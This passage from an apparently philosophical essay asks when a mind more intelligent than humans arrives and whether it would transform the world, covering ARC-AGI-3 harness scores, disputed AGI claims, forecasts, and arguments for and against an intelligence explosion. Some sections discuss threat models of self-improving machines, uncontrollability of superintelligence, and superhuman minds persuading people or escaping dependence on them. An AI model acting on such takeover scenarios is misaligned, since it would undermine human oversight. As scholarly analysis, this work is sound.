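As with the invented Systems A and B, the ranking depends on how much weight each test gets. If we can't tell which of two machines is more intelligent, we should not expect to be able to tell exactly when one of them became more intelligent than us.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a direct comparison with ordinary people. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries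 out its moves.

With the lower-scoring Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. One could defend the higher score on the grounds that human players don't have to forget their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it tests every company's model the same way, and because the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

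The harness also affects how big the advance looks. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous jump. OpenAI already knew how much such settings matter. In July it had reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that scores tripled when it let a model retain its reasoning and condense its history.

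Anyone who wants to say when the point was reached must therefore decide what counts as part of the mind and what counts as its equipment. If the Provider Adapter is part of the mind, Astra matched the public on these games in September 2026. If it is equipment, the best model that month still scored less than two-thirds of the maximum.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so whether a system qualifies also depends on how efficiency is measured. With the Provider Adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But it would almost certainly be less efficient than humans if efficiency were measured by energy. ARC Prize estimates that a human player's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, while Astra's run cost over $17,000.

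ARC Prize had wrongly expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Earlier in 2026, its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Within months, a weakness that had looked basic was largely gone. If every weakness disappeared that quickly and at about the same time, Baumann's argument would fail.

So far it has not happened to every weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded what the agents wrote, as conference reviewers would.

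The agents did all of the engineering, debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. The original authors nevertheless scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Their automated reviews of their own drafts never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of rethinking the project.

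This combination is unusual in people. A researcher who can run hundreds of experiments unaided can usually also tell when a project is failing, so we tend to infer the second skill from the first. With machines the inference is unsafe. Even specialists guess badly: of eleven collaborators who answered the question before seeing any results, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors that they could not resolve. (Most did foresee the lack of creativity and judgement.)

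Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but the study did not include Astra, which might have done better.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. He released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument, because a machine-generated written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

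The first reports left the status of the proof unclear. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* quotes Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who verified the work on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications, but it also describes the claim as not yet independently verified.

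If the proof stands, the episode makes the dating problem worse. Judges can easily recognise a machine that is slightly worse than they are, because they can see its mistakes, but they may not be able to follow what a better machine did. Mathematicians can use Lean in such cases, but no similar program can check a military strategy or a diplomatic proposal, so people would have to wait and see how things turned out.

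### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) recounts. He did not say which model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Because Musk was judging AI by its strongest abilities and LeCun by its weakest, they could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the singularity has happened.

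Matching people is a lower threshold than surpassing them, and experts disagree about whether machines have reached it. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models are already AGI. According to Erika Johnson's description of the article for their university, it sets out three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy, the second is expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third, superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four scholars held that the best models had reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third.

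Their main argument is that critics ask more of machines than of people. We call people generally intelligent even though no human being can do every cognitive task, so gaps in ability shouldn't disqualify a machine either. This directly challenges the strict definition that Baumann criticises, since no individual can do every task that some person or other can do.

One reply is that people can fill their gaps. A mathematician who has never driven can take lessons, whereas AI models do not automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, counts continuous learning among the problems that researchers still have to solve. The disagreement is then about whether to define general intelligence by what a system can do now or by what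 it can learn to do, as ARC Prize does.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects on different grounds. In February, he, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro wrote a rebuttal to claims that AGI had arrived. According to Capraro's summary, relayed in the blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), general intelligence originally meant robustness, reliability and the ability to generalise. Success on benchmarks shows none of these, he argues, because a system can do well on them and still fail on something new. Capraro adds that quite different processes can produce the same behaviour.

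Seven months later Astra did very well on games designed to be new to it, which weakens the argument from novelty. Marcus became slightly less sceptical. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum user, gleem, quotes his first reaction to Astra, which was that reports suggested a genuine advance but he wanted to see more. Doubt remains about reliability outside closed games, and ARC Prize shares it. When the foundation launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It declined to call Astra AGI because the test's games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh went further in Information Age, suggesting that no single test could ever establish something "general".

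Others were less cautious. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that his company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Marcus made the same complaint about Huang. The research firm Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, criticized Marcus in turn, saying that he had helped to write a definition of AGI and then moved the debate to ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

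Forrester's charge suggests that some people who deny that AGI has arrived are really denying that a greater mind has. Chen and his colleagues distinguish AGI from a greater mind, so one can accept their whole argument and still say that the greater-mind criterion is unmet. A confirmed proof of the Riemann hypothesis would plausibly be one of the breakthroughs in their third tier. Even then, it would show superhuman ability in mathematics, while the cars in LeCun's example would still need drivers.

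### How definitions move forecasts

The same ambiguity affects predictions. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The second question uses a stricter definition, which also requires a robot to assemble a model car. In a copy of the question list from late July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for the first question, about two years away, and October 2032 for the second, a little over six years away.

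*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a more demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the institute's median expert forecast it for 2050.

The gap between 2032 and 2050 can't all come from the definition, since different people answered the two surveys. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But it also put its question to superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, and their median was 2047. Two different groups given the same definition had medians only three years apart, which suggests that the definition accounts for a good part of the gap between the surveys.

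Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, two or three years after Brockman thinks it arrived. Both men know the technology well, so they probably mean different things by the word rather than disagreeing that much about what today's systems can do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

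Forecasters can avoid the problem by naming particular tests in advance, so that everyone knows when a forecast has come true. But passing those tests may not mean that a more intelligent mind has been created. ARC-AGI-3 shows how a machine can pass a test for general intelligence while the people who built the test decline to call the machine generally intelligent.

### When a vague boundary is good enough

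A defender of the greater-mind criterion can accept all this and reply that a vague criterion can still separate the clear cases, as the word "mammal" does. A pocket calculator is clearly not a greater mind, and a machine that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity clearly would be. The arguments about Astra show that it is a borderline case, but a concept can be good even if it has borderline cases.

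This defence is fair for some purposes. A historian in 2100 who wants to know whether humans ever created a greater mind needs only the clear cases, and could reasonably date the event to, for example, "the 2020s and 2030s". The third of the four tests requires only a rough date after the fact. The defence is less useful to someone who has to act on the date. A law or contract that takes effect when machines surpass people would need a precise condition, and people would go to court over whether a machine was "more intelligent than any human".

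How much the vagueness matters also depends on the speed of the takeoff. In Vinge's hard takeoff, a machine would satisfy every definition in the same week, and nobody would care about the differences between them. In a soft takeoff, the borderline period lasts for years, as it did from year 0 to year 6 in the invented example, and a great deal could happen during that time. The computer scientist Sameer Singh makes a similar point in Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, saying that much of what AI could do to society does not depend on crossing this threshold.

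Baumann's argument weakens the defence further, because if abilities stay uneven, the first indisputable case of a more intelligent mind will come too late to warn anyone, as Good's machine did in the example of the century of progress. People could instead watch for separate, datable achievements, such as a research paper that expert reviewers accept or a car that needs no driver in any weather. These would give earlier and clearer signals, but relying on them would mean giving up the idea that the singularity happens at one moment, when a greater mind comes into existence.

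## Whether a more intelligent mind would bring the transformation

The date of the first greater mind matters only if that mind changes how people live. This is the second of the four tests, and the greater-mind criterion would fail it if a greater mind appeared and changed little, or if the transformation came without one. The case that a greater mind would be enough to bring the transformation starts with Good's brief argument for an intelligence explosion.

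### Good's argument in steps

Those few lines contain at least seven steps, some of which Good leaves unstated.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than any person.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine.
5. So the ultraintelligent machine can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
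6. That machine can design a still more intelligent one, and so on.
7. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

The difficulty begins at step 5, the inference that a machine smarter than its designers can design something smarter than itself. Chalmers argues that if the machine is a better designer than we are, it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one we can design. The machine we built is at most as intelligent as that best one, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.

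Good's argument works only if a better designer can always make a better product. A better designer might just make the same product sooner or more cheaply. At noughts and crosses, for example, a world champion and a bright ten-year-old both draw against careful opponents, because neither can do better than a draw. Machine intelligence surely has more room for improvement than noughts and crosses, but we can't tell how much from Good's argument.

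Step 3 also compares the machine with any one person, while the designers in step 4 are a group. Good's machine far surpasses every person, and that margin might make up for the designers' greater number. The greater-mind criterion doesn't require such a margin. A machine that is only slightly more intelligent than each of 10,000 engineers may be unable to repeat what they did together.

Step 6 needs a further assumption, because an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than the best human designer, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine is more intelligent than the last, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the human designer.

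Good had set a lower threshold in a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes on his website. The machine only had to be "good enough" for people to set it to work designing a better one. Good expected that all the problems of science and technology would then be handed over to machines. In this version, the explosion starts with skill at design, which a machine could have without being more intelligent than anyone.

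### Chalmers's version

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into stages. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
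3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also applies only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious problem for the argument is one such defeater, that human life may end long before a singularity.

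AI+ already meets the greater-mind criterion. But the benefits and dangers that Chalmers has in mind, from a cure for every known disease to the end of the human race, come with the explosion that leads to AI++. If he is right, meeting the criterion would bring the transformation only if premise 3 is true and no defeater intervenes. For example, a company could meet the criterion by building a greater mind but prevent the explosion by refusing to let it design anything.

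Premise 2 rests on extendible methods, the methods of creating intelligence that people can easily improve. Replying to his critics, Chalmers points out that a small amount of extendibility is enough, because the method only has to take us from a machine that matches people to one that is somewhat better. That makes the premise plausible. Premise 3 rests instead on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that skill at designing intelligent systems always rises in proportion to intelligence. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its makers can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and this continues, the 25th machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the original makers.

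The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit, as in the example that stops at 21%. Chalmers answered that his definitions already set a minimum size for each step. This answers the objection formally, but he accepts that one can still doubt whether machines could keep taking steps of that size.

His evidence that they could is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, seems to lead to a large difference in what they design, since Turing designed a computer and an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. It is also unclear that the difference in ability was small, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent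 than he was but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad seems right. The example shows that design ability can matter enormously at one moment, but premise 3 requires the gains to continue through many generations of machines.

### Naam's argument from rising difficulty

Naam argues that the gains would soon fade because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. He notes that computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet chemists still can't model most molecules exactly. Even the fastest approximate methods require work proportional to the square of the problem's size, so doubling the size quadruples the work.

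If designing intelligence is also an N² problem, a designer with twice the ability could build a machine only about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent. Naam imagines an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it. That AI would design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, the successor would design one 19% more intelligent than itself, and the series would level off at twice the intelligence of the first AI.

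Naam adds that a takeoff could still happen if the difficulty of creating intelligence grew linearly or very nearly so. The outcome depends on how close to linear the growth is. The table repeats his calculation for other exponents, always assuming that the first machine is twice as intelligent as the team that built it.

| Work needed to design intelligence N | Gain of the second machine | Gain of the third machine | Highest level, compared with the first machine |
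|---|---|---|---|
| N² | 41% | 19% | 2 times |
| N^1.5 | 59% | 36% | 4 times |
| N^1.25 | 74% | 56% | 16 times |
| N^1.1 | 88% | 77% | 1,024 times |
| N | 100% | 100% | no limit |

In the row for N^1.1, each gain is smaller than the one before, as Naam predicts, but the series still ends with a machine a thousand times as intelligent as the first. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out a transformation. Nobody knows the right exponent. Naam takes N² from chemistry by analogy, and designing minds may be easier or harder than simulating molecules.

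The result also depends on the size of the first machine's lead. If the machine is only 10% more intelligent than its team, the N² series stops at 1.1 times the first machine's intelligence, and the N^1.1 series stops at 2.6 times. Naam expects the first smarter-than-human AI to be far less intelligent than its team as a whole, and he doubts that it would take over the world.

He supports this with the example of Intel, where a feedback loop between chips and chip design has existed for decades, yet the doubling time of computing power has stayed roughly constant. The example is weaker evidence than it looks because the loop depends on human engineers, and better chips don't make them more intelligent. If machines did the engineers' work, every part of the loop could improve.

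William Hertling, another science-fiction writer, agrees with Naam about the sudden takeoff in a reply to him, and adds that an AI would need time to test its ideas. If it tried 1,000 possible improvements to itself, and each took 10 hours of training and 2 hours of tests, one round would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. Running the tests in parallel would help, but Hertling assumes that the first such AI would occupy 10,000 computers, so its owners could not afford many copies.

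### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The history of research gives Naam's argument some support. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that drug companies spent on research, American regulators approved over forty drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but research on them became eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept up the rate by using far more people and money.

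Thorstad grants that machines would handle large stocks of knowledge better than human researchers, which would help with part of the problem, though the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them. In his example of computer chips, however, progress stayed exponential because effort grew fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Machines that design machines would add to research effort, so the outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty.

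Bostrom divides the effort that designers put into a system by the difficulty of improving it, and his model of an explosion requires the difficulty to fall as the system becomes more intelligent. He supports this by supposing that capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the figures for chips show that effort was far from constant.

A single slow component can also limit how much a process speeds up. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects such bottlenecks especially in hardware, because people have to mine materials, build factories and supply energy, and it is hard to imagine all of this becoming thousands of times more efficient overnight.

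His most direct challenge concerns the link between computing power and intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. In 1998, Vinge similarly imagined that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, and called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He offered it as an explanation that analysts in 2050 might give if no singularity had happened, not as his own belief.

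The chess ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the scale is already logarithmic. A lead of 400 points makes a player a 10-to-1 favourite, and 800 points a 100-to-1 favourite. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad could fairly reply that defenders should say which scale they mean and why it matters for designing AI.

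Defenders have begun to look for such evidence. According to *New report*, the key question in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is how much an investment in thinking returns, and whether the return can be reinvested to become smarter still. He reads the growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that additional brain size brought increasing benefits to survival and reproduction. But reproductive success is a poor measure of the ability to design better minds. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, claim only that there is "a good chance" of vastly superhuman AI following human-level AI through this kind of self-improvement, which is more defensible than Good's "unquestionably".

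Thorstad argues that the claim that an explosion will happen is extraordinary and needs much stronger evidence than anyone has given, though he doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible. He also allows that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to going a little beyond current knowledge. So even if he is right about the explosion, people could still meet the greater-mind criterion by creating a mind more intelligent than any human, but that mind would have no vastly superior successors for a long time.

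### More's two assumptions

Even an intelligence explosion would not change daily life until its products reached farms, hospitals and offices. The philosopher Max More, commenting on Vinge's idea in 1998, questioned the assumption that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically. He separately questioned the assumption that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks once a greater mind existed.

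More argued against expecting superintelligence to arrive quickly. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves much smarter. He did not see why machines of the same ability should do better. Very fast human-level minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

Max More doubted overnight change even more strongly, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work.

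Vinge disagreed about the dependence on people. In his reply to another commentator, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, he thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not rely much on the people left behind. They would probably have to use our infrastructure first to build theirs, though a mind good enough at persuasion or business might not find this difficult.

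More's argument about the pace of change weakens Vinge's timetable more than it weakens the criterion. If the consequences of a more intelligent mind took twenty years to spread, its creation would still have caused them, and people would have twenty years' warning. The criterion is harder to reconcile with More's view that the effect would depend on how many superintelligences were at work as well as on how far each outperformed people, and that one or a few would not speed up the economy much. If he is right, the number of such minds matters as much as their intelligence.

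### An economy of copied minds

Hanson, the economist who collected the 1998 comments, made a similar point about growth. A smarter or faster mind makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises the world's output once but doesn't necessarily make it keep growing faster afterwards. Hanson has nevertheless described an economy that would grow faster than any in history without requiring a mind more intelligent than a human.

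In the model, as Sandberg describes it, computers at first complement human workers. An engineer with a computer gets more done, so computers raise the demand for skilled people. Machines that could replace the engineer are possible but too expensive. As the price of computing falls, machines begin to take over the engineer's work, and from then on human wages fall along with the price of the machines.

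Growth then speeds up for two reasons. Computers improve faster than most other technology, so an economy whose workers are computers benefits in everything it does. Factories can also make more machines whenever there is work for them, while a human worker takes about twenty years to grow up. In Hanson's model, the growth rate becomes at least ten times what it is today, and output doubles in months instead of years. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. To double every six months, it would have to grow by 300% a year.

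Sandberg expects similar effects from whole brain emulations. Once a company has scanned one good engineer, it can run as many copies of her as it can buy hardware for. As an invented example, suppose the hardware for one copy costs $60,000 and each copy earns $15,000 a month after expenses. If all the earnings go to more hardware, the number of copies doubles every four months, growing from one to 4,096 in four years. If the hardware cost half as much, the number would double every two months.

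The growth wouldn't make the individual copies rich. Their wages fall as their number rises, and Hanson predicts that the population of machine minds may quickly reach the limits of its resources, leaving less for each to consume. Whether ordinary people became richer would depend on their keeping a constant share of the capital. Sandberg reports that the main conclusions held after several changes to the model, such as letting technology respond to the economy or giving machines an advantage only in certain jobs.

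Thorstad's bottlenecks would affect this economy as well. It would need new chip factories and power stations, and the doubling would slow down if construction could not keep up. But his other objections do not apply to the model, because the minds in it become cheaper without becoming more intelligent. That requires only that the price of computing keep falling for long enough.

A defender of the greater-mind criterion could count the whole population of emulations as a greater mind. But then it is hard to deny that Intel or the present world economy is one too, in which case the singularity would have already happened. She could also argue that so many researchers would probably soon build a mind more intelligent than any human. That may be true, but this mind would be a result of the transformation rather than its cause.

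The same problem arises with what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose AI systems with human-level intelligence design processors and double computing speed with every two years of their own work. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then run on the faster processors, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. In theory, computing speed becomes infinite within four years. The laws of physics prevent that, although Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits. He also holds that speed alone doesn't increase intelligence, so by his own definitions a speed explosion could happen without AI+.

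Hertling relies on both copying and speed in his reply to Naam. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that first needs 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and only one after twenty, so the world could go from one such AI to a civilization of them in two decades. He compares this with chess, where millions of computers can run a program that beats the strongest human players, of whom there are perhaps a few thousand. But the added chess ability changed very little outside chess, because the world had no use for so much of it. Copied minds would transform the economy only if they could do many kinds of work that people want done.

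### Overtaking without acceleration

Acceleration isn't necessary either. In the linear takeover, machines that gain a steady 3 points a year reach the human level of 100 after 30 years. Sandberg suggests that our impression of intelligence, and possibly its power to affect the world, might rise exponentially as intelligence rises steadily. Suppose that a machine's influence doubles with every 10 points. After 20 years, its influence is an eighth of a person's, and most people ignore it. Its influence equals a person's after 30 years, and is 8 times as great after 40 and 64 times as great after 50.

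This case supports the greater-mind criterion. The machines never get faster at improving themselves, and everything Thorstad says about explosions could be true, but the machines still overtake people in the middle of the change. This result depends on the assumed link between intelligence and influence. If influence also grew at a steady rate, the machines would have only 60% more influence than a person after 50 years.

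Sandberg regards Hanson's model as an economic version of the linear takeover, in which machines pass people in economic efficiency. A machine can do this by doing the same work at a lower cost. Neither Hanson's model nor the linear takeover involves an intelligence explosion, but only the linear takeover as Sandberg first describes it includes a mind more intelligent than ours.

### Nanotechnology without superintelligence

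On the other hand, Vinge and Bostrom expected no singularity in a world with mature nanotechnology but no superintelligence, because the difficulty of design would hold back progress however cheap manufacturing became. Bostrom thought several years would pass before most things were made with nanotechnology.

Bostrom thought superintelligence without nanotechnology was more likely to bring the transformation than nanotechnology without superintelligence. It could not turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but it might change important features of the world in a very short time. He also doubted that either technology would exist for long without the other. Nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware as powerful as a brain, and he guessed that superintelligence might follow within a few years.

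The example is a good reason to think that manufacturing is not enough and that design would soon become the bottleneck. It doesn't show that only a more intelligent mind could remove that bottleneck, since a million emulated engineers would also do a great deal of design work. Vinge might answer that some systems are too complicated for human-level minds, however many there are. Hanson argued against this view in 1998, pointing out that groups of people already understand and manage things that no individual could.

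### One better mind or a million average ones

This disagreement depends on how well copies of a mind can share work, as a calculation shows. Suppose that an average researcher produces 1 unit of useful results a year and the best researcher produces 50. A greater mind that is 10% more productive than the best researcher produces 55. The alternative is a million emulated copies of the average researcher. The table compares the output of each with that of one average researcher, under four invented assumptions about how well the copies can share the work.

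| Assumption | One greater mind | A million average copies |
|---|---|---|
| The work divides perfectly | 55 | 1,000,000 |
| Output rises with the square root of the number of copies | 55 | 1,000 |
| Output rises with the fourth root of the number of copies | 55 | 32 |
| There is a single project, and 5% of it must happen in sequence | 55 | 20 |

The copies easily outperform the greater mind when the work divides well. They still do better when they duplicate so much effort that a million of them produce only a thousand times as much as one. They do worse when most of their work is redundant, or when a single project has even a few steps that must be done in order. The greater mind finishes each step faster, at least when the delay comes from thinking and not from waiting for cells to grow.

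The fourth row applies to one project at a time, but an economy has many projects, and the copies can work on different ones. So the greater mind has the advantage if the transformation depends on one difficult piece of research, such as designing a more intelligent successor, as in Good's account. The copies have the advantage if the transformation consists of more work getting done in thousands of industries, as in Hanson's.

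Two other assumptions could reverse these results. First, copies of the same person have the same training and habits, so a million of them may all fail at a hard problem in the same way. A company could avoid this by copying many different people. Second, the problem might need an idea that no average researcher would have, and then more copies would not help, just as more years would not help Vinge's dog. But a mind that is only 10% more productive than the best researcher may not have the idea either.

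A million copies of a human-level mind probably would not transform the world immediately, and neither would a single more intelligent mind. There are already several million human researchers, so a million more would speed up research without changing its character, and one excellent researcher would hardly be noticeable. Any transformation would depend on what happened next. If the number of copies doubled every four months, there would be 64 million after two years. If the more intelligent mind designed a better one, and each successor did the same, the outcome would depend on the exponent in Naam's calculation.

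A greater mind that runs as software can also be copied, and a million copies would outperform a million average researchers at everything in the example. Its owners have to choose between quality and numbers only while the greater mind is too expensive to copy. If it needs 10,000 computers, as Hertling supposes, and an average mind needs one, they could run either one mind that does the work of 55 researchers or 10,000 minds that each do the work of one.

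## Loss of predictability as the criterion

Writers who hold the event-horizon view define the singularity as the point beyond which our present models of the future fail. For them, a mind more intelligent than ours is important because it would cause that failure. A million copies of an average researcher might get more done than one such mind, but we could predict roughly what they would do, because they would think much as we do.

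### Why Vinge tied it to superhuman minds

Vinge encountered the loss of predictability as a practical problem in writing fiction. According to *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, he once proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence to the science-fiction editor John W. Campbell, who told him that nobody could write it. A writer can say that a character is a genius, but to show her plans he has to think of them himself. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine version of his essay, Vinge describes the same problem spreading among writers who tried to work out what technology would do. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond it.

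Long Now, a foundation for long-term thinking, quotes characters in Vinge's fiction who call the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied" and add that those models are beyond our intelligence. This second condition matters because old models fail whenever something important changes, and people normally build better ones. The future becomes unpredictable to us only if we can't understand the new ones.

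The usual argument that we couldn't understand smarter minds comes from chess. In Yudkowsky's description of the event-horizon school, you would have to play at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) claims to prove more generally that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives this proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person can exist.

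The proof establishes less than it seems to. It rules out predicting every decision, and Yampolskiy accepts that people might still do better than chance. It also assumes that the person works unaided. Deep Blue's engineers could have found its next move by running a second copy of the program, which would not have made them great chess players. (With a greater mind this would mean creating another greater mind, so it is not much of an escape.)

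The argument also applies only to domains with room for surprises. A superintelligence can't surprise us at noughts and crosses, since we already know the best strategy. *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" if it has too many strategies for us to find the best ones, as in chess, or if the rules we know don't determine what is achievable, as in geopolitics. Most domains people want to forecast are rich in at least one of these ways.

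### Moves and results

The phrase "we can't predict what a smarter mind will do" can express three different claims, and chess separates them.

| Claim | Is it true of a beginner who plays a grandmaster? |
|---|---|
| We can't foresee its particular actions | Yes, she can't name the next move |
| We can't foresee the outcome | No, she knows she will lose |
| We can't know anything about what it will do | No, she also knows the rules and what her opponent wants |

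Suppose that at each turn the beginner can narrow the grandmaster's choice to five moves but has no idea which is best. Her chance of guessing all forty of his moves in a game is about 1 in 10<sup>28</sup>, yet she can be almost certain that she will lose. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* compares the grandmaster with an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. His moves would be just as hard to guess, but she might well win. Her prediction of the result therefore depends on knowing how her opponent chooses his moves.

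*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, describes this state of mind as growing less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of where they will lead. The name honours Vinge, but the article rejects the claim that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves. The strong version of the event-horizon view makes this mistake when it concludes, from our inability to predict Deep Blue's next move, that the whole future is absolutely unpredictable.

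However, the result is predictable only when one side is much stronger. According to *Chess and Informatics*, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by only 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Nobody could have been sure of that score beforehand. A machine that had only just overtaken us might therefore be the hardest to forecast, because we could predict neither its moves nor who would win.

Prediction is also easier in chess than in the wider world. A beginner knows that the program is trying to checkmate her and won't reach out and upset the board, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out. Knowing that a greater mind will get what it wants tells us little if we don't know what that is. And if two greater minds want incompatible things, they can't both succeed.

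### The 1998 exchange

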